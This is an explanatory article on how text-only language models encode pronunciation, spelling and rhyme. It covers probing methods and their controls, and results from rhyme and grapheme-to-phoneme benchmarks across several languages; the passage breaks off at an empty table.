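# What language models learn about pronunciation and other hidden regularities from text, and why they cannot always use it

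## What it means for a model to know something it cannot say

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of each text. Much of what a model learns this way is explicit in the writing, such as facts, phrases and word order. Few texts describe how their words sound or which letters make them up, yet models trained only on text write rhyming verse and can often spell. Researchers who examine the inside of such models find a good deal of this unstated information there, in some cases more than the models' answers suggest. Pronunciation is convenient for studying this gap because dictionaries record the right answers and a text-only model has never received a sound.

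Suppose a model offers *cough* and *tough* as a rhyme, but a researcher can correctly work out each word's vowel from the vectors inside the model. The model then holds the information that rules the pair out, and still gives the wrong answer. Real cases come close to this hypothetical one. In *Rhyme or Reason*, Allen (2024) asked two chatbots about *cough* and *rough*. Microsoft's Copilot first correctly listed the pair as an eye rhyme (words that look alike but sound different). When then asked whether the two rhyme, it answered yes, because both end in "-ough", "even though their pronunciations are different". ChatGPT also answered yes, and gave "uff" as the ending of both words. These are single exchanges with products of early 2024, and Allen had only the answers, not the vectors inside the models. Copilot did at least state a fact in response to one question that had no effect on its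 answer to the next. ChatGPT's reply is equally consistent with the model lacking the information.

### Writing down sounds

Phonemes are the units of sound that distinguish words. English /k/ and /t/ are separate phonemes because *cap* and *tap* are different words. The International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) gives each speech sound its own symbol. ARPAbet represents English sounds with capital letters, which computers handle easily. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard reference in this research, transcribes English words in ARPAbet using 39 phonemes. Grapheme-to-phoneme conversion turns a written word into its phonemes, so *cat* becomes K AE T.

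In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) define a perfect rhyme as a pair of words that share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, whatever the spelling. *Night* and *kite* rhyme by this definition. Liao and Shi's example of a non-rhyme is *cough* and *tough*, which have different vowels.

| Word | IPA | ARPAbet | From the stressed vowel on |
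| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| night | /naɪt/ | N AY T | AY T |
| kite | /kaɪt/ | K AY T | AY T |
| cough | /kɔf/ | K AO F | AO F |
| tough | /tʌf/ | T AH F | AH F |

### From a word to the next token

*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) studies rhyming in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. We can use one of its prompts to trace how the model processes a word: "Here are a few examples of words that rhyme with clean:". Most current language models process this prompt in broadly the same way.

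A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. A token is often a whole word, as *clean* is here, and sometimes a piece of one. The model uses the number to look up the token's embedding in a table. In this model, each embedding is a vector of 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and the result is the hidden state at that position and layer. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, giving more weight to some positions than to others, while other components transform the vector at each position separately.

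The copying matters because the model predicts the next word from the last position, which holds a colon, and a colon's embedding contains no information about *clean*. McLaughlin and colleagues found one attention head that does much of this copying. At the colon, it attends to the position of the rhyme word, and its output favours tokens that sound similar.

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state *h* with a stored vector *w* for each token on the list. Apart from a rescaling step, the product *w · h* is that token's logit, or score. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling procedure either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. For *clean*, the most probable token was *keen*. All of this makes up one forward pass. To get the next token, the program appends *keen* to the text and runs the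 model again.

The tokenizer replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a number that does not encode its spelling or sound. The numbers for *clean* and *keen* have no more in common than those of any other two words. The model learns whatever its embeddings hold about letters or sounds during training, because that information helps it predict text. When the tokenizer splits a word, the pieces need not follow the word's sounds. Liao and Shi give the example of *musical*, which has the syllables *mu-si-cal* but which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into *mus* and *ical*. Even a model that received letters would still have trouble with *cough* and *tough*, which share four of their five letters but do not rhyme.

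### Decodable, used, accessible

Saying that a model "knows" how *tough* sounds could mean several things. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inside-Out* that the research literature does not clearly define knowledge for language models. It helps to drop the word and ask what researchers have measured.

Information is decodable if a researcher can read it from the model's embeddings or hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the vowel of a word, from these vectors. McLaughlin and colleagues trained one on the embeddings of single-token words, and it predicted the right phonemes for about 96% of them. The same probe scored 42% on randomly generated embeddings, which contain no phonetic information, so the evidence that the model's embeddings encode pronunciation is the gap between the two scores.

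Probing experiments need controls because a probe can learn on its own. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that a flexible probe may memorise its training examples, leading the researcher to credit the model with something the probe learned. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a test for this by Hewitt and Liang, who retrained probes on randomly assigned labels. A probe that does well on those labels is memorising. Linear probes mostly did badly on them and non-linear probes did better, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

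Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. It does if altering the information inside the model changes the answer in the way the researcher predicted. McLaughlin and colleagues took the probe's vector for the vowel of *leet* (ξ) and its vector for the vowel /ɛ/ (μ), and replaced the embedding *E* of *leet* with *E* + *c*(μ − ξ). As they raised *c*, the model's suggested rhymes tended to move from words with /iː/ to words with /ɛ/. The direction of the change matters because almost any sufficiently rough disturbance will change a model's answer. A shift towards rhymes with the new vowel is hard to explain unless rhyming depends on what was altered.

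Plenty of decodable information fails this test. Hidden states can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier step produced and no later step uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the resulting model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe recovered a statistical quantity very well from the hidden states of OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, but interventions had no effect on the output, even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into many features. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than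 deleting an equal number that only the probe depended on.

Models can also use information that probes barely detect, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the middle layers where probes recovered little about the count, although swapping the contents of those positions changed the answer. A failed intervention can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to work in which later components partly made up for attention heads that researchers had switched off.

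Information is accessible if the model can express it in its output, given a stated prompt and a stated amount of computation. The evidence for this is the model's answers under those conditions. Gekhman and colleagues explain that one generated answer is a poor test because it can change with the wording of the question or the sampling procedure, and because a model may produce a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one. Changing the task can matter more than changing the wording or the sampling. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mark the rhymes in existing poems. The models often missed pairs with different spellings, such as *praise* and *days*, and grouped words like *she*, *blue*, *glide* and *alone*, which share little more than a final letter.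 Yet models of this kind write rhymed poetry without difficulty, as Plecháč and colleagues note.

They attributed the errors to the models' lack of any phonetic representation, but the marked-up poems alone cannot show whether the models lacked one or had one and failed to apply it to this task. McLaughlin and colleagues found phonemes encoded even in the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than any of the three.

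A model may fail to use information in its answer even when its rhyming depends on that information. McLaughlin and colleagues examined one hundred rhyming runs by hand to see what the main rhyming head was adding at the last position. In 55% of the runs, the head favoured the right sounds and a correct rhyme appeared among the model's ten most probable next tokens. In 25%, it favoured the right sounds but no correct rhyme appeared. In 18% both went wrong, and no run succeeded without the right sounds. The sample is small and the standard was loose, since the head counted as right if five of its top ten tokens were suitable. They also did not intervene on each failed run, so the evidence that the head matters comes from its average effect over other prompts.

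One reason this can happen is the way a model computes its final scores. To choose between two answers with stored vectors *w₁* and *w₂*, the model in effect computes (*w₁* − *w₂*) · *h*, where *h* is the hidden state. Only the part of *h* that lies along *w₁* − *w₂* affects the choice, whereas a probe can read *h* along any direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this situation in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from its training. The model's hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before its output did, because the information lay along a direction that did not yet affect the final scores.

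Such a gap does not prove that the information is missing from the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, construct a small counterexample, adapted here to rhymes. A model must answer "rhyme" or "no rhyme". Its score for "rhyme" is always 0, and its score for "no rhyme" is −2 when the words rhyme and −1 when they do not. The model therefore always answers "rhyme" and gets *cough* and *tough* wrong, while a probe on its hidden state could be right on all of its errors. But the scores also separate the two cases perfectly, and the information is lost only when the model picks the highest score. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues use a stricter notion of hidden knowledge, which compares internal states with everything the output probabilities reveal, not just with the answer the model gave.

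The information a model uses may not be the information a probe found. A model might pair *night* with *kite* because the two often end neighbouring lines of verse, without using a representation of their vowels. Testing whether it uses that representation requires an intervention, such as altering the representation and checking whether the model still pairs the words.

Papers differ in their terms, and the word "used" can be confusing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls information "used" when it shows up in the model's final choice, and measures it as the mutual information between the right answer and that choice. Because this measures the model's output, it is a measure of accessibility. A model could draw on a word's vowel in a middle layer, lose that information in a later layer, and score zero.

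### Competence, and words on the tip of the tongue

Linguists have long distinguished what speakers know from what they say. Noam Chomsky called knowledge of a language competence, and its actual use, including slips and memory lapses, performance. Liao and Shi use the first term for what probes find in hidden states. The term fits in one respect, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't prove that a speaker lacks the grammar. But competence in Chomsky's sense is knowledge that speakers use when they speak. A probe result does not show whether the model uses the information, so a property does not count as competence just because it can be decoded.

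The tip-of-the-tongue state looks like a closer match. A person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it. They can often give its first letter, and they recognise it at once when someone else says it. As with the model, they can retrieve only part of the information. But the rhyme errors show no equivalent of the feeling of knowing, since ChatGPT gave Allen the "uff" ending without any sign of difficulty. The person also has the meaning and is looking for the sound, whereas the model has the word in its prompt and fails to apply the sound.

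A more exact comparison is with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury and can impair word-finding. People with aphasia sometimes say a real word that sounds like the one they want. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) found no match between models and patients on these sound-based errors, and concludes that text statistics do not capture which words sound alike. The mismatch limits the analogy, but the conclusion goes too far. McLaughlin and colleagues found representations of phonemes in a text-trained model, along with a component that promotes similar-sounding words, although they studied a different model and did not test whether similar-sounding words compete in it as they do in people.

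### Inability and refusal

Developers also train models to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions that could do serious harm. Such a model may hold the information, and may even be able to write it out in full under a different prompt, but training has raised the score of a refusal above the score of the answer. Failures with rhyme have a different cause. No developer has a reason to train a model to rhyme *cough* with *tough*, and the model gives a wrong answer rather than an apology. In both cases a probe may find information that is missing from the output, so investigators cannot use a successful probe to distinguish them. They need to know how the developers trained the model, or to test whether rewording the request is enough to bring out the answer.

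## How pronunciation can be learned from text, and how models do when tested

A text-only model learns about pronunciation only from the effects of speech on writing, such as rhymes, puns, and misspellings based on how words sound. It can learn a rule from some of this evidence, meaning a link between letters and sounds that also applies to words that weren't in its training text. Other evidence provides an item, which is a fact about one word or one pair of words.

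### Traces of sound in writing

| Trace | Example | What it shows | Mainly teaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular spelling | *cake*, *lake*, *make* | Words with the same ending tend to rhyme | A rule |
| Dictionary transcription | *tough* /tʌf/ | Every phoneme of one word | An item |
| Rhymed verse | *praise* and *days* at the ends of neighbouring lines | The two words end in the same sounds | An item |
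| Pun | "Lettuce pray" | *Lettuce* sounds like *let us* | An item |
| Misspelling | *nite* for *night* | *-ight* sounds like *-ite* | A rule, if the same error turns up in many words |
| Transliteration | *Leicester* in Russian letters as Лестер ("Lester") | Part of the English spelling is silent | An item |
| *A* or *an* | "an hour" | *Hour* begins with a vowel sound | An item |
| *A* or *an* | "an FBI agent" | The name of the letter F begins with a vowel sound | A rule |

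The last column gives tendencies. A single transcription shows how one word is pronounced, but a dictionary with thousands of them also shows that *-ight* nearly always stands for the phonemes AY T. A model that learns this pattern can use it to transcribe a word that isn't in the dictionary. Similarly, most English names are written in Russian letters by fairly regular correspondences, though *Leicester* is an exception.

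A model mostly has to memorise irregular words. Only a few common English words, such as *hour*, *honest* and *heir*, start with a silent *h*, and a rule drawn from them would be wrong for *house*. "An FBI agent", *an MP* and *an NGO* all follow one rule, which is that the article matches the sound of the first letter's name. The model still has to memorise some exceptions to this rule, because people pronounce NATO as a word and therefore write "a NATO summit".

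These traces help a model predict text because sound affects which words come next. After *an*, the next word can be *hour* but not *house*. In a rhyming couplet, the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, which rules out most words.

To apply a rule about spelling, a model needs to know how the word is spelled. To work out that *FBI* takes *an*, it needs to know that the word begins with F, but it may receive *FBI* as a single number.

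### How models learn the letters inside tokens

Two early studies found that models recover much of the spelling that the tokenizer hides. In *Models in a Spelling Bee* (2022), Itzhak and Levy trained a small network to spell out a token from its embedding alone. With embeddings from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, the network could spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly. They also gave a model information about spelling before its ordinary training, and it learned to predict text at almost the same rate as a model without this help. This suggests that a model soon learns whatever it needs to know about spelling for prediction.

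Kaushal and Mahowald ran a simpler test on more models in *What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?* (2022). They trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, for example whether *cat* contains an *a*. The classifiers did well, generally better on larger models, and the result also held for the Arabic, Devanagari and Cyrillic scripts.

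They offered two explanations for how models learn which letters a token contains. One is that a word's spelling is related to its grammatical role. English adverbs often end in *-ly*, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs has also learned something about their letters.

The other explanation is that tokenizers are inconsistent. A tokenizer might keep *rhyme* whole but split *rhyming* into *rhy* and *ming*, and a capital letter or a typo may change the split. These variants occur in similar contexts, so it helps the model to represent them as related. The tokenizer splits some variants into very short pieces, even single letters, and the model can use these to connect a whole-word token to its spelling. People also sometimes state spellings directly, as in "that's Smyth with a *y*".

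Both studies show that letters can be decoded from embeddings. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues looked at what models could write, and found that language models that receive no letters can spell almost perfectly once they are large enough. They called this the "spelling miracle" because a token's spelling is so hard to infer from the contexts in which it appears. But a model that spells a whole word correctly may still fail to pick out its third letter.

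A model that has learned which letters are in its tokens can apply a pronunciation rule for *-ight* to all the words that contain it. Otherwise it has to learn the sound of each token separately.

### What patterns alone reveal about sounds

English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation, as *cough* and *tough* show. In *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) removed spelling from the input by converting transcripts of speech around young children into IPA. They then trained a small language model for each of 11 languages, with every phoneme as one token. Each model learns to predict the next phoneme from the ones before it, with no information about how any phoneme sounds.

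Goriely and Buttery then tested whether the models' hidden states encode nine distinctive features, the yes-or-no properties by which linguists classify phonemes. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on all of a language's phonemes except one, had it classify the one left out, and repeated this for every phoneme. A probe therefore could not succeed by memorising which phonemes have the feature. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

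The probe for "syllabic", a feature that broadly separates vowels from consonants, scored highest in all 11 languages. The models can learn this split because a consonant usually has a vowel next to it, so tracking which of the two has just occurred helps them predict what follows. No probe succeeded on "delayed release", which separates stops such as /t/ from affricates such as the first sound of *chip*. These sounds differ in how the mouth reopens after closing, and Goriely and Buttery point out that their models receive no information about timing.

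Nearly all of the nine probes beat chance in Mandarin, but only two did in Spanish. Much of this difference may be due to the number of trials, because each phoneme counts as one trial and the Spanish data has 24 phonemes, while the Mandarin data has 99 because it counts every combination of vowel and tone separately.

The study shows how much structure can be learned just from which units occur next to each other, and each model saw only about 500,000 words. But an ordinary language model has a harder task. Goriely and Buttery's models received the first sounds of *cat* and *kite* as the same symbol, whereas a model that reads spelling has to discover that *c* and *k* can stand for one sound. The phonemes were also more uniform than real speech, because a program produced them from written transcripts and missed much of the variation between accents.

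A model could not learn what a vowel sounds like from any amount of such data. Suppose all English speakers swapped the sounds /s/ and /m/ in every word but kept the spelling. *Sap* would sound like today's *map*. Words that rhyme now would still rhyme, and puns would still work. Only explicit descriptions of speech and a few words that imitate sounds, such as *hiss*, would have to change. Text determines the relations between sounds, such as which are the same and which can replace one another, but not their acoustics.

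Writers describe sounds, so a model can learn from a phonetics textbook that /s/ is a hiss, but it is unclear how much models learn from such descriptions. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tests models with text-only questions about properties such as pitch and loudness, and reports that they often lack this everyday knowledge.

Rhyme, homophony (words sounding the same) and syllable count depend only on relations between sounds. A model could in principle get them right without information about acoustics, so its inability to hear does not by itself explain failures on these tasks.

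### English words in 2024 and since

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) was one of the first broad tests of how well models answer questions about pronunciation. It tested six models on three English tasks: transcribing a word in IPA, listing five rhymes for a word, and counting the syllables in a sentence. The best commercial models of the time did fairly well but scored lower than everything they were compared with.

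| Task | Best model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing common words | Claude 3 Sonnet, 52.7% | Conversion program, 62.4% |
| Transcribing rarer words | Claude 3 Sonnet, 40.2% | Conversion program, 52.8% |
| Finding rhymes for common words | GPT-4, 69.1% | Two native speakers, 86.4% |
| Finding rhymes for rare words | GPT-4, 46.1% | Two native speakers, 60.4% |
| Counting syllables in a sentence | Claude 3 Sonnet, 55.3% | One proficient speaker, 90.0% |

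The transcription scores probably understate what the models knew. An answer counted only if every symbol matched the reference. Even the conversion program, which looks words up in a pronunciation dictionary, missed more than a third of common words. Some of those misses were probably due to different notation or a different acceptable pronunciation, and the models would have lost marks for the same reasons.

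Syllable counting is strict in another way, since one miscounted word makes the answer for the whole sentence wrong. A model that counted 95% of words correctly would get only about 60% of ten-word sentences right. GPT-4 scored 23.3% on this task, less than half of Claude 3 Sonnet's score, although the two were almost equal at transcription. The difference apparently came from the counting, or how they went about it, rather than from their knowledge of how words sound.

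All six models transcribed common words better than rare ones. Memorising many pronunciations would produce this gap, but there are other possible explanations. The people in the rhyming task also did much worse on rare words, even though they had a grasp of English sounds.

Suvarna and colleagues also compared words that OpenAI's tokenizer keeps whole with words that it splits. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly transcribed 64.8% of the whole words and 47.3% of the split ones, while GPT-4 scored 58.0% and 49.2%. They suggest that splitting a word may destroy information about its sound. But Claude does not use OpenAI's tokenizer, and its score fell about twice as far as GPT-4's. Split words also tend to be longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake when every symbol has to match.

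Newer models have closed some of this gap, though the evidence is mixed. In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,000 multiple-choice questions on 48 topics about sound, from noise types to word stress, and tested 12 open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Rhyme was the hardest topic, with an average score of 48.7%, followed by syllables and stress at 49.1%. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25% on average.

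Lu and colleagues see this as a "fundamental limitation of text-only pre-training", because models never encounter the sound of a word. But most of the models also failed on questions such as whether *cat* and *hat* form a perfect rhyme. Both words end in *-at*, so a model could answer correctly from spelling, without recordings. Because spelling can reveal a rhyme, the choice of test words matters. Liao and Shi use only rhyming pairs that differ in their last three letters, so a model cannot find the rhymes just by comparing endings. This excludes pairs like *procrastination* and *verification*.

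Commercial models did much better on the benchmark's phonetic questions, which include questions about rhyme. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 92% and 95%, but Lu and colleagues had used those three models to draft the questions. GPT-4o, which they did not use for drafting, scored 90%, compared with 79% for the best open model, Microsoft's Phi-4-14B. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o on audio as well as text, so its score does not show how much a model can learn from text alone.

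Knowledge from text was useful for understanding actual sound. Lu and colleagues connected eight of the open models to a component that processes recordings, without changing the language models. The models that had done better on the written questions generally did better with recordings too.

### Made-up words

Any real English word may have a transcription somewhere in a model's training text, so the model could have memorized a correct answer. Tests can avoid this problem by using made-up words such as *dake*, which no dictionary lists but most English speakers would rhyme with *cake*.

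A University of Waterloo thesis, *Investigating LLM's Knowledge about English G2P Rules and Pronunciation with Pseudo-words*, compared how models and people pronounce made-up words. Where all the human participants agreed on a pronunciation, 80% of the models' answers matched it. The models also varied more from one run to the next on the words that people disagreed about. These results are good evidence that models learn something general about English spelling and sound, since made-up words have no dictionary entry to recall. They do not show what form that knowledge takes. A model might pronounce *dake* by applying a rule about a final silent *e* or by analogy with *cake* and *lake*. The same question is open for people.

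In many cases, the models' answers were far from anything people said. The thesis identifies several tendencies behind these errors, and more than half of them are forms of oversimplification, in which the models used the most common sound for a spelling where people took more of the word into account. Unanimous cases are presumably also the easiest, so the 80% is weak evidence of how models do on harder words.

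In the thesis, GPT-5.4, the most powerful model tested, did not do significantly better than the much weaker Llama 3. SpeechT5, a far smaller system that learns from speech as well as text, was more human-like than all the language models on several measures. Models evidently learn a good deal about pronunciation from text, but they seem to learn it more efficiently from speech.

The models' success with made-up words may not extend beyond sound. People also associate parts of unfamiliar words with meanings. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested whether language models respond to such patterns and found that they are much less sensitive to them than people are.

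### Reading Japanese aloud

Most Japanese kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, have more than one reading, and the right one depends on the context. The sequence 米原発 can mean "American nuclear power plant", read *bei-genpatsu*, or "departing from Maibara", read *maibara-hatsu*. Japanese also has kana, characters that stand for syllables and match the sounds closely, so researchers can test a model by having it rewrite a sentence in kana.

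Koriyama (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, tested more than 30 models on 3,000 Japanese sentences in two ways. In the first, the model split the sentence into words and gave the reading of each, and a program then applied fixed rules, such as one for the particle は, which is written *ha* but pronounced *wa*. In the second, the model produced the finished kana directly.

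Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.52% of characters wrong with the program's help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.53% wrong without it. The best conventional tool, OpenJTalk, got 1.03% wrong. The comparison is fair because OpenJTalk's output went through the same fixed rules. OpenJTalk did badly on words missing from its dictionary, such as the term for a sabre-toothed tiger. Claude misread the common word for "real name", *honmyō*, as *honme*.

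These are among the strongest results for any pronunciation task, and the models achieved them with their reasoning modes off or set low. Japanese publishers often print small kana beside difficult kanji, so training text states many readings outright. A model could therefore do very well by memorising the readings of many words and using context to choose between them, so the results do not show that the models derive readings from rules.

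Google's Gemma 3 had a much lower error rate at larger sizes, falling from 34.8% with 4 billion parameters to 5.8% with 27 billion. Training on more Japanese text also helped, cutting the error rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 6.6% to 2.9%. On made-up English words, however, GPT-5.4 gained little over Llama 3. These results would fit the idea that larger models mainly memorise more words and use context better, and improve less at pronouncing words they have never met. The two studies used different languages and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

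### Knowing a reading and applying it

Some models can give the pronunciation of a word and still fail at a task that depends on it. *YOMI-Bench* (Mibayashi, Takamura and Yanaka, 2026) tested both abilities in Japanese. In its test, words rhyme if they have the same sequence of vowels, as *kakusei* ("awakening") and *gakusei* ("student") do. GPT-4o gave the correct reading for 96% of words with single-reading kanji, but it chose the correct rhyme for such words from four options only 58% of the time.

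GPT-4o's score fell to 26%, about the level of guessing, when the same kind of question was written in kana. Kana spell out the vowels, so not knowing the readings cannot explain the failure. GPT-5 was right at least 99.8% of the time in both versions.

GPT-5 scored lower, at 78%, when it had to produce a rhyme itself. Llama-3.1-Swallow, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 85%, even though it had picked the right option only 30% of the time with kanji and 50% with kana. The scoring may partly explain this, because Mibayashi and colleagues accepted any string with the right vowels, even non-words, and they mention no rule against repeating the word in the question.

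Copying is a risk in such tests. Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) found in *Phun-Bench* that some models reused the last characters of a given line when asked for a Chinese sentence that rhymes with it. They told the models not to do this and rejected any answer that did.

Yue, Shen and Lu designed their benchmark to separate recalling a pronunciation from applying it. Models generally beat people at giving the pinyin, the official romanisation, of 5,345 characters that have a single reading. The researchers then replaced the characters in well-known four-character idioms with others that sound the same. For instance, 人杰地灵 became 仁截帝聆, which is meaningless but also pronounced *rén jié dì líng*. Such a string is unlikely to occur in any training text, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

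Native speakers recovered nearly all the idioms, but the models did much worse. With puns, the models found the punning word more than 90% of the time but named the word it stood for much less often. The eight models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better, as GPT-5 did in Japanese.

Changing the prompt can also make a model that seemed to lack knowledge do moderately well. *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, a 2026 study of Modern Greek, found that GPT-4o identified between 7.7% and 50.0% of rhymes correctly, depending on the prompt. Claude 4.5 ranged from 26.9% to 53.8%. All the scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test set had only 26 items, so small differences mean nothing. But GPT-4o went from 2 correct answers to 13, and a researcher who had tried only the worst prompt would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about Greek rhyme.

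Other errors have little to do with sound. On the poems that Plecháč and colleagues used, no general model matched a dedicated rhyme-recognition program in any of seven languages, though Claude came close in French. In one ballad, only every second line rhymes, but the model treated it as rhyming couplets and so paired words that do not rhyme. It may have learned how those words sound but defaulted to a more common verse form.

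Correct answers are also hard to interpret. Suvarna and colleagues print four models' transcriptions of *brass*, all correct. A model could have memorised the transcription, since online dictionaries give it beside the word, or worked out the sounds from the letters. The answer would look the same either way. Tests with made-up words show that a model is able to generalise, but not whether it did so for *brass*.

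## Reading pronunciation from a model's internal states

Probes can show something about how a model stores what it has learned about pronunciation. In American English, *brass*, *hand* and *cat* share a vowel. If a probe trained on some words can detect this vowel in others, the vectors of words with that vowel have something in common. The probe could not do this if the model stored each pronunciation as an unrelated entry. However, probes cannot settle whether the model memorised its transcription of *brass* or worked it out from the letters.

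### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's embeddings encode the presence of the sound /k/.

1. The researcher looks up a few thousand words in a pronouncing dictionary and labels each one 1 if it contains /k/ and 0 if it does not. *Queen* and *ache* get a 1, while *knee* and *city* get a 0.
2. The researcher records the model's vector *h* for each word. The model itself stays unchanged throughout.
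3. The researcher sets some words aside, often a fifth of them. On the rest, a fitting procedure looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w · h* + *b* is positive for words with /k/ and negative for words without it.
4. The researcher applies the finished formula to the words set aside and counts how often it is right.

This is a linear probe for a yes-or-no property. For a quantity such as the number of syllables, the procedure fits *w · h* + *b* to the number itself. The score depends on the kind of probe and the words used to train it as well as on the model, as Belinkov points out, so a score of, say, 88% means little without something to compare it with.

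### Why the score needs a control

A good fit on the training words does not show that the embeddings encode pronunciation. An embedding in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so the probe has 2,048 weights to adjust. With that many weights, it can generally fit any labels on up to 2,048 words, even labels chosen by coin toss. It only has to tell the words apart, which it can do whenever each word has its own vector.

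A control with random vectors measures how well a probe can score without information about pronunciation. The researcher replaces every embedding with random numbers, keeps the true labels and retrains the probe. The new vectors still identify the words but contain nothing about how they sound, so the probe's score must come from memorising words or guessing common labels.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did the reverse, keeping the model's vectors and replacing the labels. They trained probes to predict grammatical categories, such as noun and adjective, from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they assigned each word a random category and used it wherever the word occurred. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real categories and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3%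 and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

A probe can score high on real labels largely by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network with random weights, and a linear probe on the output still scored 96.3% on the real labels.

The flexible probe often labelled the word *Systems* in company names like *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural name, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe found separate signs of "plural" and "name" and combined them. A probe for sounds could similarly combine information about letters into a pronunciation that the model does not represent.

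### Phonemes in Llama's embeddings

McLaughlin and colleagues used pronunciations from the WikiPron database to train a probe with one set of weights for each of 44 English phonemes. The weights form a table that turns a 2,048-number embedding into 44 scores, one per phoneme. The probe found the right phonemes for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% with random embeddings.

The 42% looks high for vectors that contain no information about sound. McLaughlin and colleagues do not report how many words they used, whether they held any back for testing, or what counted as correct, and their appendices cover other experiments. But the score helps narrow down the possibilities. If a word counted as correct only when the probe named exactly its phonemes, random vectors should score close to zero on held-out words, because no single set of phonemes is common enough to guess. If each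 "present" or "absent" answer was scored separately, the probe could score about 90% by always answering "absent", since a short word contains perhaps four of the 44 phonemes.

A score of 42% is easiest to explain if they tested the probe on words it had trained on. The vocabulary has several thousand suitable words (a later plot covers 5,742), so a probe with 2,048 weights per phoneme could memorise many of them but not all. Another possibility is that the scoring gave partial credit for each phoneme the word contains, since a probe could get some credit by always predicting the most common phonemes.

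If the probe saw its test words in training, its 96% score also partly reflects memorisation and does not show how well it would do on new words. But both probes had the same opportunity to memorise, so the gap between their scores means the real embeddings must contain something related to phonemes that random ones lack.

The probe could be detecting spelling rather than pronunciation. Kaushal and Mahowald found that classifiers can predict which letters a token contains from its embedding, and letters predict English sounds fairly well. The control cannot separate the two because random vectors contain no information about spelling either. A better comparison, which McLaughlin and colleagues do not report, would train the same probe on plain lists of each word's letters and measure how much more accurate it is on embeddings.

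Another limitation is that the probe identifies which phonemes occur in a word but not their order, so *cat*, *act* and *tack* all have the same correct answer. Its output is therefore not enough to tell which of the three rhymes with *hat*.

The table of weights offers some evidence that the model learned more than spelling. Each row is a vector for one phoneme. McLaughlin and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the output of the model's main rhyming head varies most, then examined how the phoneme vectors are arranged along them. Voiced consonants such as /b/ and /d/ were displaced in a consistent way from their voiceless partners /p/ and /t/, although nothing in the letters *b* and *p* marks them as a pair. Vowels fell roughly into order by how far forward and how open the mouth is when saying them, except that /ɪ/ and /a/ were out of place. But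 McLaughlin and colleagues chose the directions that showed the consonant patterns most clearly, and they did not check how often a few dozen random points would look as orderly.

### Rhymes, syllables and transcriptions

Liao and Shi probed six models, the newest of which, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. They trained their probes on the hidden state at the last token of each input, using 80% of the examples, then tested them on the other 20% and averaged the results over ten random splits.

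For rhyme, the probe took a pair of words and predicted whether they rhyme. Liao and Shi assembled 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs, requiring the rhyming words to differ in their last three letters. For the other tasks, they used 2,000 common English words, and the probe predicted either a word's number of syllables or its full transcription.

| Model | Parameters | Rhyme, accuracy | Syllables, R² | Transcription, R² |
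| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
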